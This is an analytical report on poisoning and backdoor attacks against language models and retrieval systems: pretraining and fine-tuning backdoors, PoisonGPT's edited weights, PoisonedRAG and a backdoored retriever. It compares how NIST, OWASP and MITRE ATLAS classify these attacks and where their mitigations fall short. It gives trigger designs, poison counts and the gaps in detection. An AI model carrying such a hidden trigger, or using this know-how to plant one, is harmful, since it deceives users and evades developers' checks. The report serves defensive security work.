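Souly and colleagues tested removal on the German backdoor, not on the gibberish backdoor that needed 250 documents. When they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor slowly became less reliable. How quickly this happened varied among three ways of mixing in the poison, but they did not think three cases were enough to explain why. In another test, they put the poison in five of about 143,000 pretraining batches, near the end. The backdoor still worked some of the time after the remaining clean training.

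Fine-tuning had a much stronger effect. Training the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions in general.

This test favours the defender, because the training targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to counter it. The team says it has not tested realistic safety training, and it calls earlier findings inconclusive. In one study it cites, gibberish backdoors survived both supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore weaken a pretraining backdoor, but a developer can't count on that.

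The experiments did not include a filter on the training data. Filtering would be difficult at this scale because, for the 13-billion-parameter model, it would mean finding 250 documents in 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 attack that teaches a model to give a particular response to a chosen prompt without that response appearing in the corpus, so a filter that searches for the response would miss the attack.

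#### Categories for the pretraining attack

In NIST's scheme, the attack's method is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). Its purpose is to make the model produce gibberish so that people can't use it, which is a loss of availability. NIST's index lists data poisoning (NISTAML.013) under availability but not backdoor poisoning, so the broader data poisoning identifier fits the attack's purpose better.

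OWASP classifies the attack as Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05), and ATLAS classifies it as Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020). If a company downloaded the finished model, OWASP's Supply Chain category (LLM04) would also apply, and the download would be a further step in ATLAS, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003).

### Fine-tuning poisoning in the same study

Souly and colleagues ran similar experiments on fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

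The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In the experiment that taught the model to answer in German, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety poisoned examples would be 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.09% of the largest.

The team also fitted formulas to its results. The one for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo is:

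success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*p*)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *p* is the number of poisoned examples. As *p* rises, the outer exponent shrinks towards zero, so success approaches 100% whatever the size of the dataset, because any positive number raised to the power of zero is 1. For a fixed success rate, the formula implies that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples.

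The formula is only approximate. It predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiments needed, though rounding in the published constants may account for some of the gap. The team warns that other formulas could fit the data equally well. The required number also depends on the training settings. When the team raised the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples instead of 90 to pass 80% success. "Near-constant" therefore applies when only the amount of clean data changes, and it doesn't give developers a safe number of bad records.

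A Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, was hard to distinguish from a clean one in ordinary use. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger, refused all of those without it, and refused 93% of those with a similar but incorrect phrase. On a set of easy science questions, the original Llama scored 95%, a version fine-tuned on clean data scored 50%, and the poisoned version scored 75%. The fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions, which partly explains why both versions did worse than the original. Each test had only 100 questions, so these figures are rough, but a company that compared the two fine-tuned versions would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned one.

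Training on clean data removed the backdoor in some conditions. When the team fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first and clean data afterward, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero within 100,000 clean examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used German questions with English answers, as they had with Pythia. About 100 of these examples brought the success rate below 30%, but not to zero. The team suspects that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes relatively few weights, which could make a backdoor easier to remove. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived safety training, but that research used other methods, and Souly and colleagues note that survival was more likely in larger models.

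Each framework puts this attack in the same category as the pretraining attack, which is NISTAML.023 in NIST, LLM05 in OWASP and AML.T0020 in MITRE ATLAS. In their discussion of data poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues describe a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, and name instruction tuning and training on human feedback alongside pretraining.

The shared categories don't distinguish how the attacker gains access. Souly and colleagues describe an attacker who reaches pretraining data through the public web and fine-tuning data by infiltrating the contractors who write it. They consider the web route practical based on earlier research, and say that researchers have studied the contractor route less. If the attacker ran the fine-tuning instead, the ATLAS technique would be Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), and NIST would classify the attacker's ability to change the weights as control of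 the model.

### PoisonGPT

In the *PoisonGPT* demonstration, Huynh and Hardouin used an existing editing method to change one fact in the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They did not need to poison any training data. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon but answered other questions normally.

They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page did not disclose that the model had been changed to give false information.

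Huynh and Hardouin compared the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy. They concluded that a model-sharing site could not rely on benchmarks to screen uploads. The conclusion is reasonable, but their result is weak support for it, because a toxic-language test would not be expected to detect a change to a fact about the moon, and they report no other benchmark. They also had a commercial interest in the problem, since their employer, Mithril Security, was developing a product to certify where models come from.

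The demonstration offers little evidence about persistence because Huynh and Hardouin report no test of whether the false fact would survive fine-tuning by a user. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers publicly admitted that the model was malicious, not because a scan or benchmark had detected it. Disabling a repository does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Mithril Security kept the model available for testing under its own name.

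*LLM Forensics*, a later work from Red Hat Research, treats this kind of edit as a separate problem and calls it fact injection. It notes that attackers can adapt editing methods that researchers designed for useful purposes, such as correcting a model's errors without retraining it.

NIST's category for PoisonGPT is model poisoning (NISTAML.051), which covers attackers who offer maliciously designed models for others to build on. This fits better than backdoor poisoning because PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, and anyone who asked about the moon landing could get the false answer. The effect resembles targeted poisoning, but NIST describes that type as an attack through training data.

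The attack falls under two entries in OWASP's 2026 list. Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) covers the change to the weights. Supply Chain (LLM04), which now includes what Invicti calls artifact-trust failure, covers the download of the model from a misspelled account. ATLAS divides the attack among several techniques and classifies the edit as Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000). PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, a third-party copy of MITRE's official case study, lists seven steps and includes the tactic Impact, so MITRE's account also covers the harm the model could do to its users.

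### PoisonedRAG and its follow-ups

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that plants texts in the collection from which a language model's software retrieves information, without changing the model. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds texts that the software will retrieve for that question and that lead the model to give that answer. The researchers measured the share of chosen questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

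On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, the attack succeeded for 97% of the chosen questions. The attacker added five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones and could not inspect the retrieval software's internals. Five earlier attacks used for comparison each succeeded less than 70% of the time.

Five texts were about 0.0002% of that collection, which is close to the percentage in the largest pretraining experiment. This is a coincidence, because the two attacks work differently. During pretraining, the 250 documents have to change weights that billions of other tokens are also changing. In retrieval, the planted texts compete only with passages relevant to one question. Most of the other 2.68 million texts are about something else, so they don't protect against the attack.

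This competition also makes the attack vulnerable. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. If the software retrieves ten passages, of which five are planted and two contain the right answer, the attacker has the advantage. If the collection covers the subject well enough that correct passages outnumber planted ones, the attack should fail. A company's best-documented policies would then be safer than an obscure rule that appears on a single page. The 2025 paper proposes CorruptRAG as a more practical attack and compares it with four existing attacks on three datasets. Vassilev and colleagues also mention Phantom, an attack that needs only one poisoned document, so defenders shouldn't treat a majority of correct passages as a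 general safeguard.

*PoisonedRAG* tested several defences and judged them insufficient. One was paraphrasing, which rewords a question to try to stop the planted texts from matching it closely. Another was flagging texts with unusual perplexity, which looks for unnatural writing and so can miss a false statement in ordinary prose, such as the false refund policy. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead proposes a detector that examines the language model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer, for signs that poisoned text has influenced it.

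Because the weights are clean, later training isn't a defence here, and the owner has to find and delete the planted texts.

The frameworks differ more over PoisonedRAG than over any of the other attacks. NIST places it under indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), where Vassilev and colleagues cite it as an example of "knowledge base poisoning" under integrity attacks (NISTAML.027). NIST therefore calls the technique poisoning but doesn't classify it as data poisoning. The closest entry in OWASP's 2026 list is Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09), which SC Media reports can let attackers "poison retrieval results". ATLAS has a separate technique for the attack, RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070).

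### A backdoored embedding model

*Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a case in which "embedding poisoning" does involve training. A dense retriever is an embedding model used for search. It learns from pairs of questions and passages with a contrastive loss, which moves the vector for a question closer to the vector for its matching passage and further from the others. An attacker who corrupts this training can teach the retriever to match a question with the wrong passage.

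The trigger in this study was a grammar error in the user's question. Ordinary users make such errors by accident, so the attacker doesn't need to type a secret phrase or even be present. Although the attacker's passages made up only 0.048% of the collection, the retriever often returned them when a question contained errors. Almost all of them stayed out of the top search results when the question had none.

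A 0.048% share is small, but in a collection the size of the one in the Natural Questions experiment, it would be about 1,290 passages. PoisonedRAG used five texts per question, so it could target around 257 questions with that many. The embedding attack has wider reach, since it can affect any question that contains a suitable error. The two studies also measure success differently. PoisonedRAG's figure is based on the language model's answers, while the dense retrieval study's figure is based on the passages the search returns, and a model may still ignore a bad passage.

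Training a retriever with hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant to a question but don't answer it, made it more susceptible to the backdoor. Developers often train this way to teach the retriever finer distinctions, so they could increase the risk while measuring an improvement in search quality. Ordinary quality tests would probably miss the backdoor, since people who write test questions tend to write them correctly.

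Replacing the embedding model and re-embedding the collection should remove the backdoor, although this isn't a result of the study. The attacker's passages would stay in the collection, where a clean retriever could still return them for questions they happen to match. Correcting users' grammar before each search would in principle remove the trigger but leave the faulty model in place.

The attack needs two categories in every framework because the attacker both corrupts a model's training and plants passages. The corrupted training fits NIST's backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). An embedding model produces numbers instead of text or images, so it belongs more naturally in NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, than in its taxonomy for generative AI, but the identifier is the same in both. The corrupted training also fits ATLAS's Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020),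 and it fits OWASP's LLM05 if OWASP's definition of poisoning still includes embedding data, as it did in 2025.

The planted passages fall under the same categories as PoisonedRAG. An organisation that recorded only those categories would delete the passages and keep using the backdoored model.

### OWASP's own mappings

OWASP has published two sets of links between its lists and other frameworks, and either might be expected to settle these assignments. The first is Appendix A of the 2026 list, which, as Cyber Security News reports, connects each of the ten risks to established standards. SC Media counts nine external frameworks and taxonomies. Cyber Security News names eight:

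- OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications and its GenAI Data Security guidance
- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, which applies that framework to generative AI
- the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* is not among the eight frameworks, and the ninth is unconfirmed. Cyber Security News isn't fully reliable on the edition's details, since it ranks Unbounded Consumption tenth and Real Python ranks it sixth. But OWASP confirms part of Cyber Security News's account by naming ATLAS, CWE and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in its own description of the mappings. OWASP also names NIST there, without specifying which NIST documents.

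OWASP links to NIST's Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, which help organisations manage risk but don't assign identifiers to individual types of attack. A company that follows these links will find advice about governing an AI system, but it won't learn that NIST classifies PoisonedRAG as indirect prompt injection. A mapping to these two documents would therefore omit the largest disagreement among the three frameworks.

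An older OWASP mapping to ATLAS can mislead readers. The Japanese translation of OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry lists AML.T0018 as the related technique, under its former name, Backdoor ML Model (now Manipulate AI Model). That technique fits PoisonGPT, whose makers edited the weights. It fits the pretraining and fine-tuning attacks less well, because those attackers only supply bad data to someone else's training, which MITRE covers under AML.T0020. OWASP probably chose AML.T0018 because the word "backdoor" matched its entry. The translator seems to have worked from drafts, so the mapping is evidence of how OWASP's contributors matched the categories in 2025 and may not reflect the 2026 appendix.

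The other set of links is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026. It connects 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO standards, ATLAS and the EU AI Act. OWASP presents it as a way to connect its own guidance with the security, risk and compliance frameworks that organisations already use. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* may be one of the 25, but this is unconfirmed.

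Even a complete crosswalk would be of limited use for classifying attacks. It can show which categories in other frameworks are related to an OWASP category, but the user has to choose the OWASP category first. The pretraining attack, the fine-tuning attack and PoisonGPT's altered weights all fall under LLM05, so looking up LLM05 would return the same list of controls for all three, and the user would have to know which attack had occurred to choose from it. For PoisonedRAG, the result would depend on whether the user started from LLM09, LLM05 or the prompt injection entry.

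### Where the frameworks disagree

The three bodies classify PoisonedRAG differently because they sort attacks by different criteria. NIST starts from the attacker's capabilities. Someone who can change a document that a model reads while in use has "resource control", which NIST assigns to indirect prompt injection, whether the document contains an instruction or only a false claim. OWASP's LLM09 covers a component, the search over stored vectors, and PoisonedRAG belongs there because it exploits that search. MITRE classifies the attack by the attacker's action, which is putting malicious content into an index.

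NIST's choice to classify attacks like PoisonedRAG as prompt injection has the least intuitive result. HackerDNA distinguishes exploiting the similarity search from exploiting a model's readiness to follow instructions, and by that distinction a planted text that only states a falsehood isn't prompt injection. But under NIST's approach, an investigator doesn't need to decide whether a sentence is a claim or an instruction, which helps because many planted documents contain both. In practice, the classification matters most for statistics. A researcher who counted incidents under NIST's data poisoning identifier would leave out every attack like PoisonedRAG, while one who searched ATLAS for techniques with "poisoning" in the name would include them.

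The frameworks disagree less sharply about PoisonGPT, differing over how many separate events it involved. NIST has one category for a malicious model that an attacker offers to others, which covers both the alteration and the distribution. OWASP separates the corrupt model from the buyer's misplaced trust. MITRE assigns separate techniques to the edit, the upload and the download. These descriptions are compatible, but converting an ATLAS record to NIST's scheme would lose the order of events, and converting a NIST record to ATLAS would require investigating how the attacker had made the model.

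The embedding attack is hard to classify mainly if it has to fit a single category, because it combines corrupted training with planted passages. All three frameworks can describe the two parts separately. They classify the training the same way, but their classifications of the passages differ for the same reasons as in PoisonedRAG.

None of the frameworks separates the pretraining attack from the fine-tuning attack, even though Souly and colleagues had to study them with different models, datasets and measurement methods. Readers have to consult the incident report or the research paper to distinguish attacks by training stage.

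The table gives the closest categories for each attack. "Official" marks a classification made by the framework's publisher. Every other entry is this report's interpretation of the framework's definitions.

| Attack | NIST AI 100-2e2025 | OWASP 2026 | MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | Do the frameworks agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining poisoning (Souly and colleagues) | Backdoor Poisoning, NISTAML.023; also Data Poisoning, NISTAML.013 | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning, AML.T0020 | Yes |
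| Fine-tuning poisoning (Souly and colleagues) | Backdoor Poisoning, NISTAML.023; also Data Poisoning, NISTAML.013 | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning, AML.T0020 | Yes |
| PoisonGPT | Model Poisoning, NISTAML.051 | LLM05 for the altered weights; LLM04 Supply Chain for the download | Poison AI Model, AML.T0018.000, as the central step; MITRE's official case study has seven steps | Partly: they divide the events differently |
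| PoisonedRAG | Indirect Prompt Injection, NISTAML.015 (official) | LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070 | No |
| Backdoored embedding model: corrupted training | Backdoor Poisoning, NISTAML.023 | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning, AML.T0020 | Yes |
| Backdoored embedding model: planted passages | Indirect Prompt Injection, NISTAML.015 | LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070 | No |

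## Whether the recommended controls differ by stage

NIST, OWASP and MITRE classify pretraining and fine-tuning attacks together, which does no harm if the same controls work against both. Most of the controls they recommend apply to any training data, and hardly any are specific to one training stage. Retrieval has several of its own controls. The stages differ more in who can apply a control and how much work it takes to undo an attack, but the recommendations contain little about either.

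### OWASP's measures in 2023–24 and 2025

OWASP's 2023–24 edition lists seven measures against training data poisoning. The 2025 entry lists ten, but most of them repeat the earlier advice in fewer words. The table numbers the measures as each edition does.

| Control | 2023–24 | 2025 | Stage that OWASP names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where data came from | 1 | 1 | None |
| Check that data is legitimate | 2 | 1 | Pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding in 2023–24; all development stages in 2025 |
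| Vet data sources or vendors | 5 | 2 | None |
| Make separate models for separate uses | 3 | 4 | Fine-tuning, as a way to make them |
| Keep the model away from unintended data sources | 4 | 3, 5 | None |
| Filter out anomalous data | 5 | 3 | Fine-tuning in 2023–24; none in 2025 |
| Use robustness techniques such as federated learning | 6 | 8 | None |
| Monitor training loss and test the model's behaviour | 7 | 9 | Training in general |
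| Attack the model in red-team exercises | 7 | 8 | None |
| Keep datasets under version control | No | 6 | None |
| Store user-supplied information in a vector database | No | 7 | None |
| Add retrieval and grounding | No | 10 | Inference |

OWASP recommends tracking the origins of data with a machine learning bill of materials, which lists the datasets, models and software that went into a system. The 2023–24 edition also told developers to verify model cards, the descriptions that publishers attach to their models.

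OWASP singled out one training stage for protection only once in the two editions. In 2023–24, it recommended anomaly detection to keep adversarial data out of "the fine-tuning process". It didn't explain why it left out pretraining, and in 2025 it dropped the reference to fine-tuning. Both editions also mention fine-tuning separate models for separate uses, but the stated aim is more accurate output. Separate models could also limit an attack, since a bad record in one model's dataset would not affect the others.

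Version control is the most useful of the new measures for training data. A team saves each version of a dataset, so it can see which records changed between two training runs and return to an earlier copy. This would reveal fine-tuning examples altered by someone who broke into the company, but not a web page that was already malicious when the developer first downloaded it, because even the first saved copy would be malicious.

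Other measures can be used at every stage but work much better at some than at others. One is monitoring training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data. An unexpected rise may be a sign of poison. Suppose the loss on poisoned text is one point higher than on clean text. In the largest pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the data, so they would raise the average loss by about 0.0000016, far too little to notice. In a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples of equal length, 90 poisoned ones would raise it by 0.09, which an engineer might notice, though the signal would fade as the model learned the poisoned examples. Checking the loss of individual documents could reveal more than the average does, but an attacker can write poisoned text that is easy to predict.

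Federated learning is a questionable control against poisoning. Several participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes to the weights to a coordinator, which combines them. The coordinator can't inspect the data because it never receives it. NIST's adversarial machine learning report treats federated learning as a setting where poisoning happens, because a malicious participant can send harmful changes. The coordinator can limit the effect of unusual changes when combining them, but federated learning doesn't provide that protection by itself.

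OWASP also changed its advice on checking a model's answers. The earlier edition recommended that people review responses and suggested Autopoison testing, which includes attacks that make a model promote a brand or refuse to respond. In 2025, OWASP dropped both and added comparing the model's output with trusted sources. All these checks examine the finished model, so they can reveal a problem without showing which stage caused it.

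### Retrieval as a remedy and a target

Two of the new measures in LLM04 in 2025 depend on retrieval. OWASP advises keeping user-supplied information in a vector database and using RAG and grounding, which means basing a model's answers on supplied sources. But in LLM08 OWASP lists poisoning among the risks to such systems, so a company that follows the LLM04 advice also takes on that risk.

The advice to use a vector database is still defensible. A false record may take effect sooner in a database than in a model's weights, but it is easier to remove. The trade-off makes sense when the company controls who can write to the database and who can retrieve each record. OWASP recommends such controls in LLM08 but doesn't mention them in LLM04, where it recommends the database, so someone who reads only LLM04 could replace one poisoning risk with another.

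The case for RAG as a remedy is weaker. OWASP's stated aim is to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up, usually with no attacker involved. Retrieval might also correct some poisoned facts. If the software gave PoisonGPT an accurate encyclopedia article along with a question about the moon landing, the model might answer from the article. But OWASP warns in LLM08 that newly retrieved information may not override what a model learned in training. Retrieval would also do little about a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, because documents about the user's question would not include an instruction to ignore the trigger.

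### The controls for vector databases

OWASP lists four controls in LLM08, and the refund example shows what each can do. In that example, a contractor with permission to upload files has added a false refund policy to a retailer's collection.

- Access control: OWASP recommends a database that checks permissions and strict partitions between groups of users. This keeps outsiders from reading or changing the collection. It doesn't stop the contractor, who has permission to upload, unless the retailer gives him a separate area or requires someone else to approve his pages.
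- Validation and source authentication: The retailer should accept data only from verified sources and audit the collection for hidden code and poisoning. The contractor is a verified source, so the retailer would also have to compare his page with the approved policy.
- Review of combined data: OWASP recommends reviewing datasets when a company merges them, and tagging records by type. A reviewer who searched for everything tagged "refunds" would find both policies and see that they conflict.
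- Logging: OWASP recommends detailed logs of retrieval that nobody can alter. These would not block the page, but the retailer could use them to find which customers had received the false policy.

Validation and review resemble OWASP's advice on training data, but the retrieval log has no close equivalent for training. When a RAG system gives a bad answer, the log can show which passages the software supplied. A language model doesn't keep a record of which training examples led to an answer, and estimating their influence is difficult, especially for a company without access to the training data.

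In its scenario about a job applicant's résumé, OWASP also recommends text extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content. OWASP presents this control as protection for a RAG collection, but a developer who scrapes web pages for pretraining or a company that turns its documents into fine-tuning examples could use the same kind of tool. A control can therefore be listed under retrieval because someone first noticed the problem there, even though it is also useful at earlier stages.

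### Containment in the 2026 edition

The 2026 OWASP list has mitigations for each risk, but those for LLM05 and LLM09 are unconfirmed. Invicti reports that LLM05 now includes fine-tuning subversion but doesn't say whether OWASP added a control for it. If OWASP did, that control might be the first in the list since the anomaly filter of 2023–24 to protect only fine-tuning.

The edition's general approach is better documented. *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*, an article from the software security company Mend.io, reports that the project leads open by telling readers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, and to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Mend.io's writer agrees and describes the change as a move from perfecting the model to containing it.

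Containment works the same way whatever the stage of the attack. If the retailer's agent can't issue a refund above a set amount without an employee's approval, the limit holds whether the bad policy came from pretraining, fine-tuning or the document collection. A company that can't examine its model's training data can still apply the limit, so containment is more valuable for a downloaded model than most of the measures in the 2025 poisoning entry.

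Containment is less effective when the harm is in the advice itself. Suppose a poisoned coding assistant recommends an insecure way of storing passwords, and a programmer adds the code to a product. The assistant needs no special permissions to do this. The company could contain the harm by requiring a security review of all new code, but the reviewers would have to recognise the mistake. Containment therefore only supplements control of the data.

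### NIST's mitigations

In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues sort mitigations by type of AI and type of attack. For predictive AI, such as image classifiers, they discuss sanitising the training data and changing the training method so that a few bad examples have less effect. For targeted attacks, which are hard to detect, they also discuss access controls, tracking data provenance and checking that datasets are intact. None of these is specific to one stage of training a language model.

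Mitigations for backdoors include trigger reconstruction. For each category that a classifier can assign, the defender searches for the smallest change that would move many different images into that category. Most categories need a fairly large change. If one needs only a small patch in the corner, the patch may be a planted trigger. The method suits a classifier with ten categories better than a language model, which has no fixed list of possible answers and whose triggers can be any phrase. Defenders can also inspect a finished model for signs of a backdoor, then prune the model or train it further.

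For the generative AI supply chain, NIST recommends that dataset publishers provide cryptographic hashes and that developers check their downloads against them. This is the closest thing to a pretraining control in any of the three frameworks, because it answers the split-view attack on lists of web addresses. The steps are simple:

1. The publisher downloads each page and computes its hash.
2. The publisher distributes the hashes with the list of addresses.
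3. The developer downloads the pages later and computes the hashes again.
4. The developer discards any page whose new hash differs from the published one.

An attacker who buys an expired domain can still replace the page, but the developer will reject the replacement because its hash won't match. The developer will also lose pages that changed for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement. Checking the hash doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when the publisher computed it, as it would be after a frontrunning attack.

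Even this control could work for fine-tuning, since someone could distribute a fine-tuning set as a list of web addresses. It matters most for pretraining because developers collect so much of that data from websites they don't own.

NIST's classification has a greater effect on the controls for retrieval. Vassilev and colleagues put PoisonedRAG under indirect prompt injection, where the mitigations mostly target instructions, such as training a model to give trusted instructions priority and filtering instructions out of third-party data. These could stop the refund page with the hidden command, but they would miss the version that gives a false policy, since it contains no instruction to ignore or remove. The NIST report also advises developers to design systems on the assumption that prompt injection will happen, which helps with both pages if the design limits what a deceived model can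 do.

### NIST's guidance for software developers

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to the development of AI models. NIST released it on 26 July 2024.

The NIST document appears to use a single practice for training, fine-tuning and aligning data, which is to confirm the data's integrity before use, although this is unconfirmed. "Aligning data" would be material that teaches a model to behave as people want, such as comparisons between answers. If this reading is right, NIST named the stages much as OWASP did in 2023 and recommended the same control for all of them. A developer would learn to check each dataset, but not that a check suitable for 1,000 examples may be useless for a web-scale corpus.

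NIST does distinguish the organisations involved. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guideline on the Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI*, the NIST document applies to AI model producers, AI system producers and AI system acquirers. In the coding assistant example, these would be the original developer, the software company that adapts the model, and the bank that buys the result. The software company is also a model producer when it fine-tunes the model. These categories help a reader identify who should act, which isn't clear from the names of the training stages alone.

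Two newer NIST projects might contain controls for poisoning at just one training stage, but this is unconfirmed. One adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls tailored to a particular use. The other, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

### The mitigations in ATLAS

MITRE links its mitigations to the techniques they address. PromptRiskDB's May 2026 copy of the MITRE entry for poisoning training data (AML.T0020) gives a total of six mitigations but lists only five.

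| Mitigation | Why MITRE links it to poisoning | Life-cycle phases |
|---|---|---|
| AI Bill of Materials (AML.M0023) | It helps users identify untrustworthy model files | Business and data understanding, data preparation, model engineering |
| Limit Model Artifact Release (AML.M0001) | Attackers can target published datasets | Business and data understanding, deployment |
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025) | Provenance can protect training data | Business and data understanding, data preparation |
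| Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) | It detects changes to data and labels | Business and data understanding, data preparation, monitoring and maintenance |
| Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) | Evaluation increases confidence that nobody has poisoned the model | Model evaluation, monitoring and maintenance |

The missing mitigation may be Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005), which lets only approved users access the training data. This is a guess, though it would be an obvious match. The links in MITRE's own July release are also unconfirmed, so the total may have changed since May.

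ATLAS assigns life-cycle phases to its mitigations, but these phases apply to any AI project and don't separate pretraining from fine-tuning. Its techniques aren't divided by stage either. A developer prepares data, trains a model and evaluates it during pretraining, and a software company goes through the same phases when it fine-tunes that model. An engineer can learn from the "Data preparation" label that the data should be sanitised before training starts, but not whether the data is a web corpus or a set of model answers.

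The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) organises its data security advice in a similar way. It recommends planning protection at the design stage, analysing, labelling and sanitising data during collection and processing, and then testing the model thoroughly. This is a useful schedule, and it applies equally to pretraining and fine-tuning.

MITRE also uses the same mitigation against several techniques. PromptRiskDB's *Sanitize Training Data* counts four for that mitigation. PromptRiskDB also links sanitisation and provenance to the compromise of a data supplier, so these two controls cover both the corruption of a dataset and the route by which the dataset reaches the victim.

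#### Why "no mitigations" is misleading for RAG poisoning

PromptRiskDB's copy of the MITRE entry for RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) shows no linked mitigations, compared with six for training data poisoning. This is weak evidence that MITRE has no defence against retrieval poisoning, because it may have a suitable control that nobody has linked to the technique.

MITRE's July 2026 data includes several controls for retrieval systems. Under Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020), which MITRE edited on 31 July, software screens retrieved documents for untrusted sources, malicious instructions, irrelevant material and sensitive data before adding them to the model's context. Under Generative AI Guidelines (AML.M0021), the developer tells the model to treat retrieved content as untrusted. The description of red-team exercises (AML.M0035) also includes retrieval systems. It is unconfirmed whether MITRE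 has now linked any of these controls to RAG Poisoning.

The false refund policy could pass all four checks, because the page comes from the company's own collection, contains no instruction, answers the customer's question and reveals nothing sensitive. MITRE's guardrails also include a groundedness check, which compares the model's answer with trusted material. If that material is the same collection the contractor changed, the false answer may pass this check too. The comparison is of little use unless the retailer keeps a separate, protected copy of its approved policies to check against.

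MITRE gives more detailed advice for protecting an agent's memory than for protecting a document collection. Memory Hardening (AML.M0031) includes checking who may write to memory, recording the source of each update, keeping known good versions and reversing suspicious changes. The retrieval guardrails check documents on the way to the model but don't restrict who can add them to the collection. All of the memory controls would also suit a RAG collection, but the mitigation covers agent state, so a company protecting a collection has to recognize that they apply.

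ATLAS has one warning specific to fine-tuning. In Generative AI Model Alignment (AML.M0022), MITRE warns that fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour a model learned earlier, so developers should plan to test the updated model. This is relevant when an employee deliberately trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but the loss can also be accidental, and MITRE doesn't present the warning as a control against poisoning.

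### What a company can do about someone else's model

The software company that turns an open-weight model into a coding assistant has very different options at each stage.

A company using a model that another developer has already pretrained usually can't inspect the pretraining data. Most of OWASP's ten measures in 2025 require access to the dataset or the training process, so the company can't vet the developer's data vendors, remove anomalous pages or watch the training loss. It could still test the model's behaviour, try to attack it, compare its answers with trusted sources and add retrieval. It can also verify the model file's checksum, as MITRE recommends in Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014), but this doesn't show whether the training data was poisoned.

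The company can screen its fine-tuning data, but the time this takes depends heavily on the size of the dataset. At one minute per record, a reviewer would need about two working days for 1,000 records and about ten months for 100,000. The clean corpus for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study was equivalent to about 155 million documents of the length they used, which would take one person nearly 1,300 working years to read at the same rate. Automated filters can cover far more text, but somebody still has to decide what to filter for and check some of the results.

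Reading a sample doesn't solve the problem, because it will probably miss a small number of poisoned records in a large dataset. If 90 of 1,000 records were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would contain about nine of them. If 90 of 100,000 were poisoned, the sample would have only about a 9% chance of containing any. Adding clean data can therefore make manual review less effective, yet Souly and colleagues found that it hardly weakened the attack.

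Poisoned documentation is the easiest case to repair because the repair needs no training run and the retrieval log can be used to find which answers the page affected. The company would still have to find code that programmers had already written on the assistant's advice.

The table summarises what the company can do once it knows what happened.

| Poisoned material | Prevention open to the company | Repair open to the company |
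|---|---|---|
| The base model's pretraining data | Choose the supplier, verify the file and test the model | Replace the model or try to train the behaviour away |
| The company's fine-tuning data | Restrict, record and screen the data | Remove the bad records and fine-tune the clean base model again |
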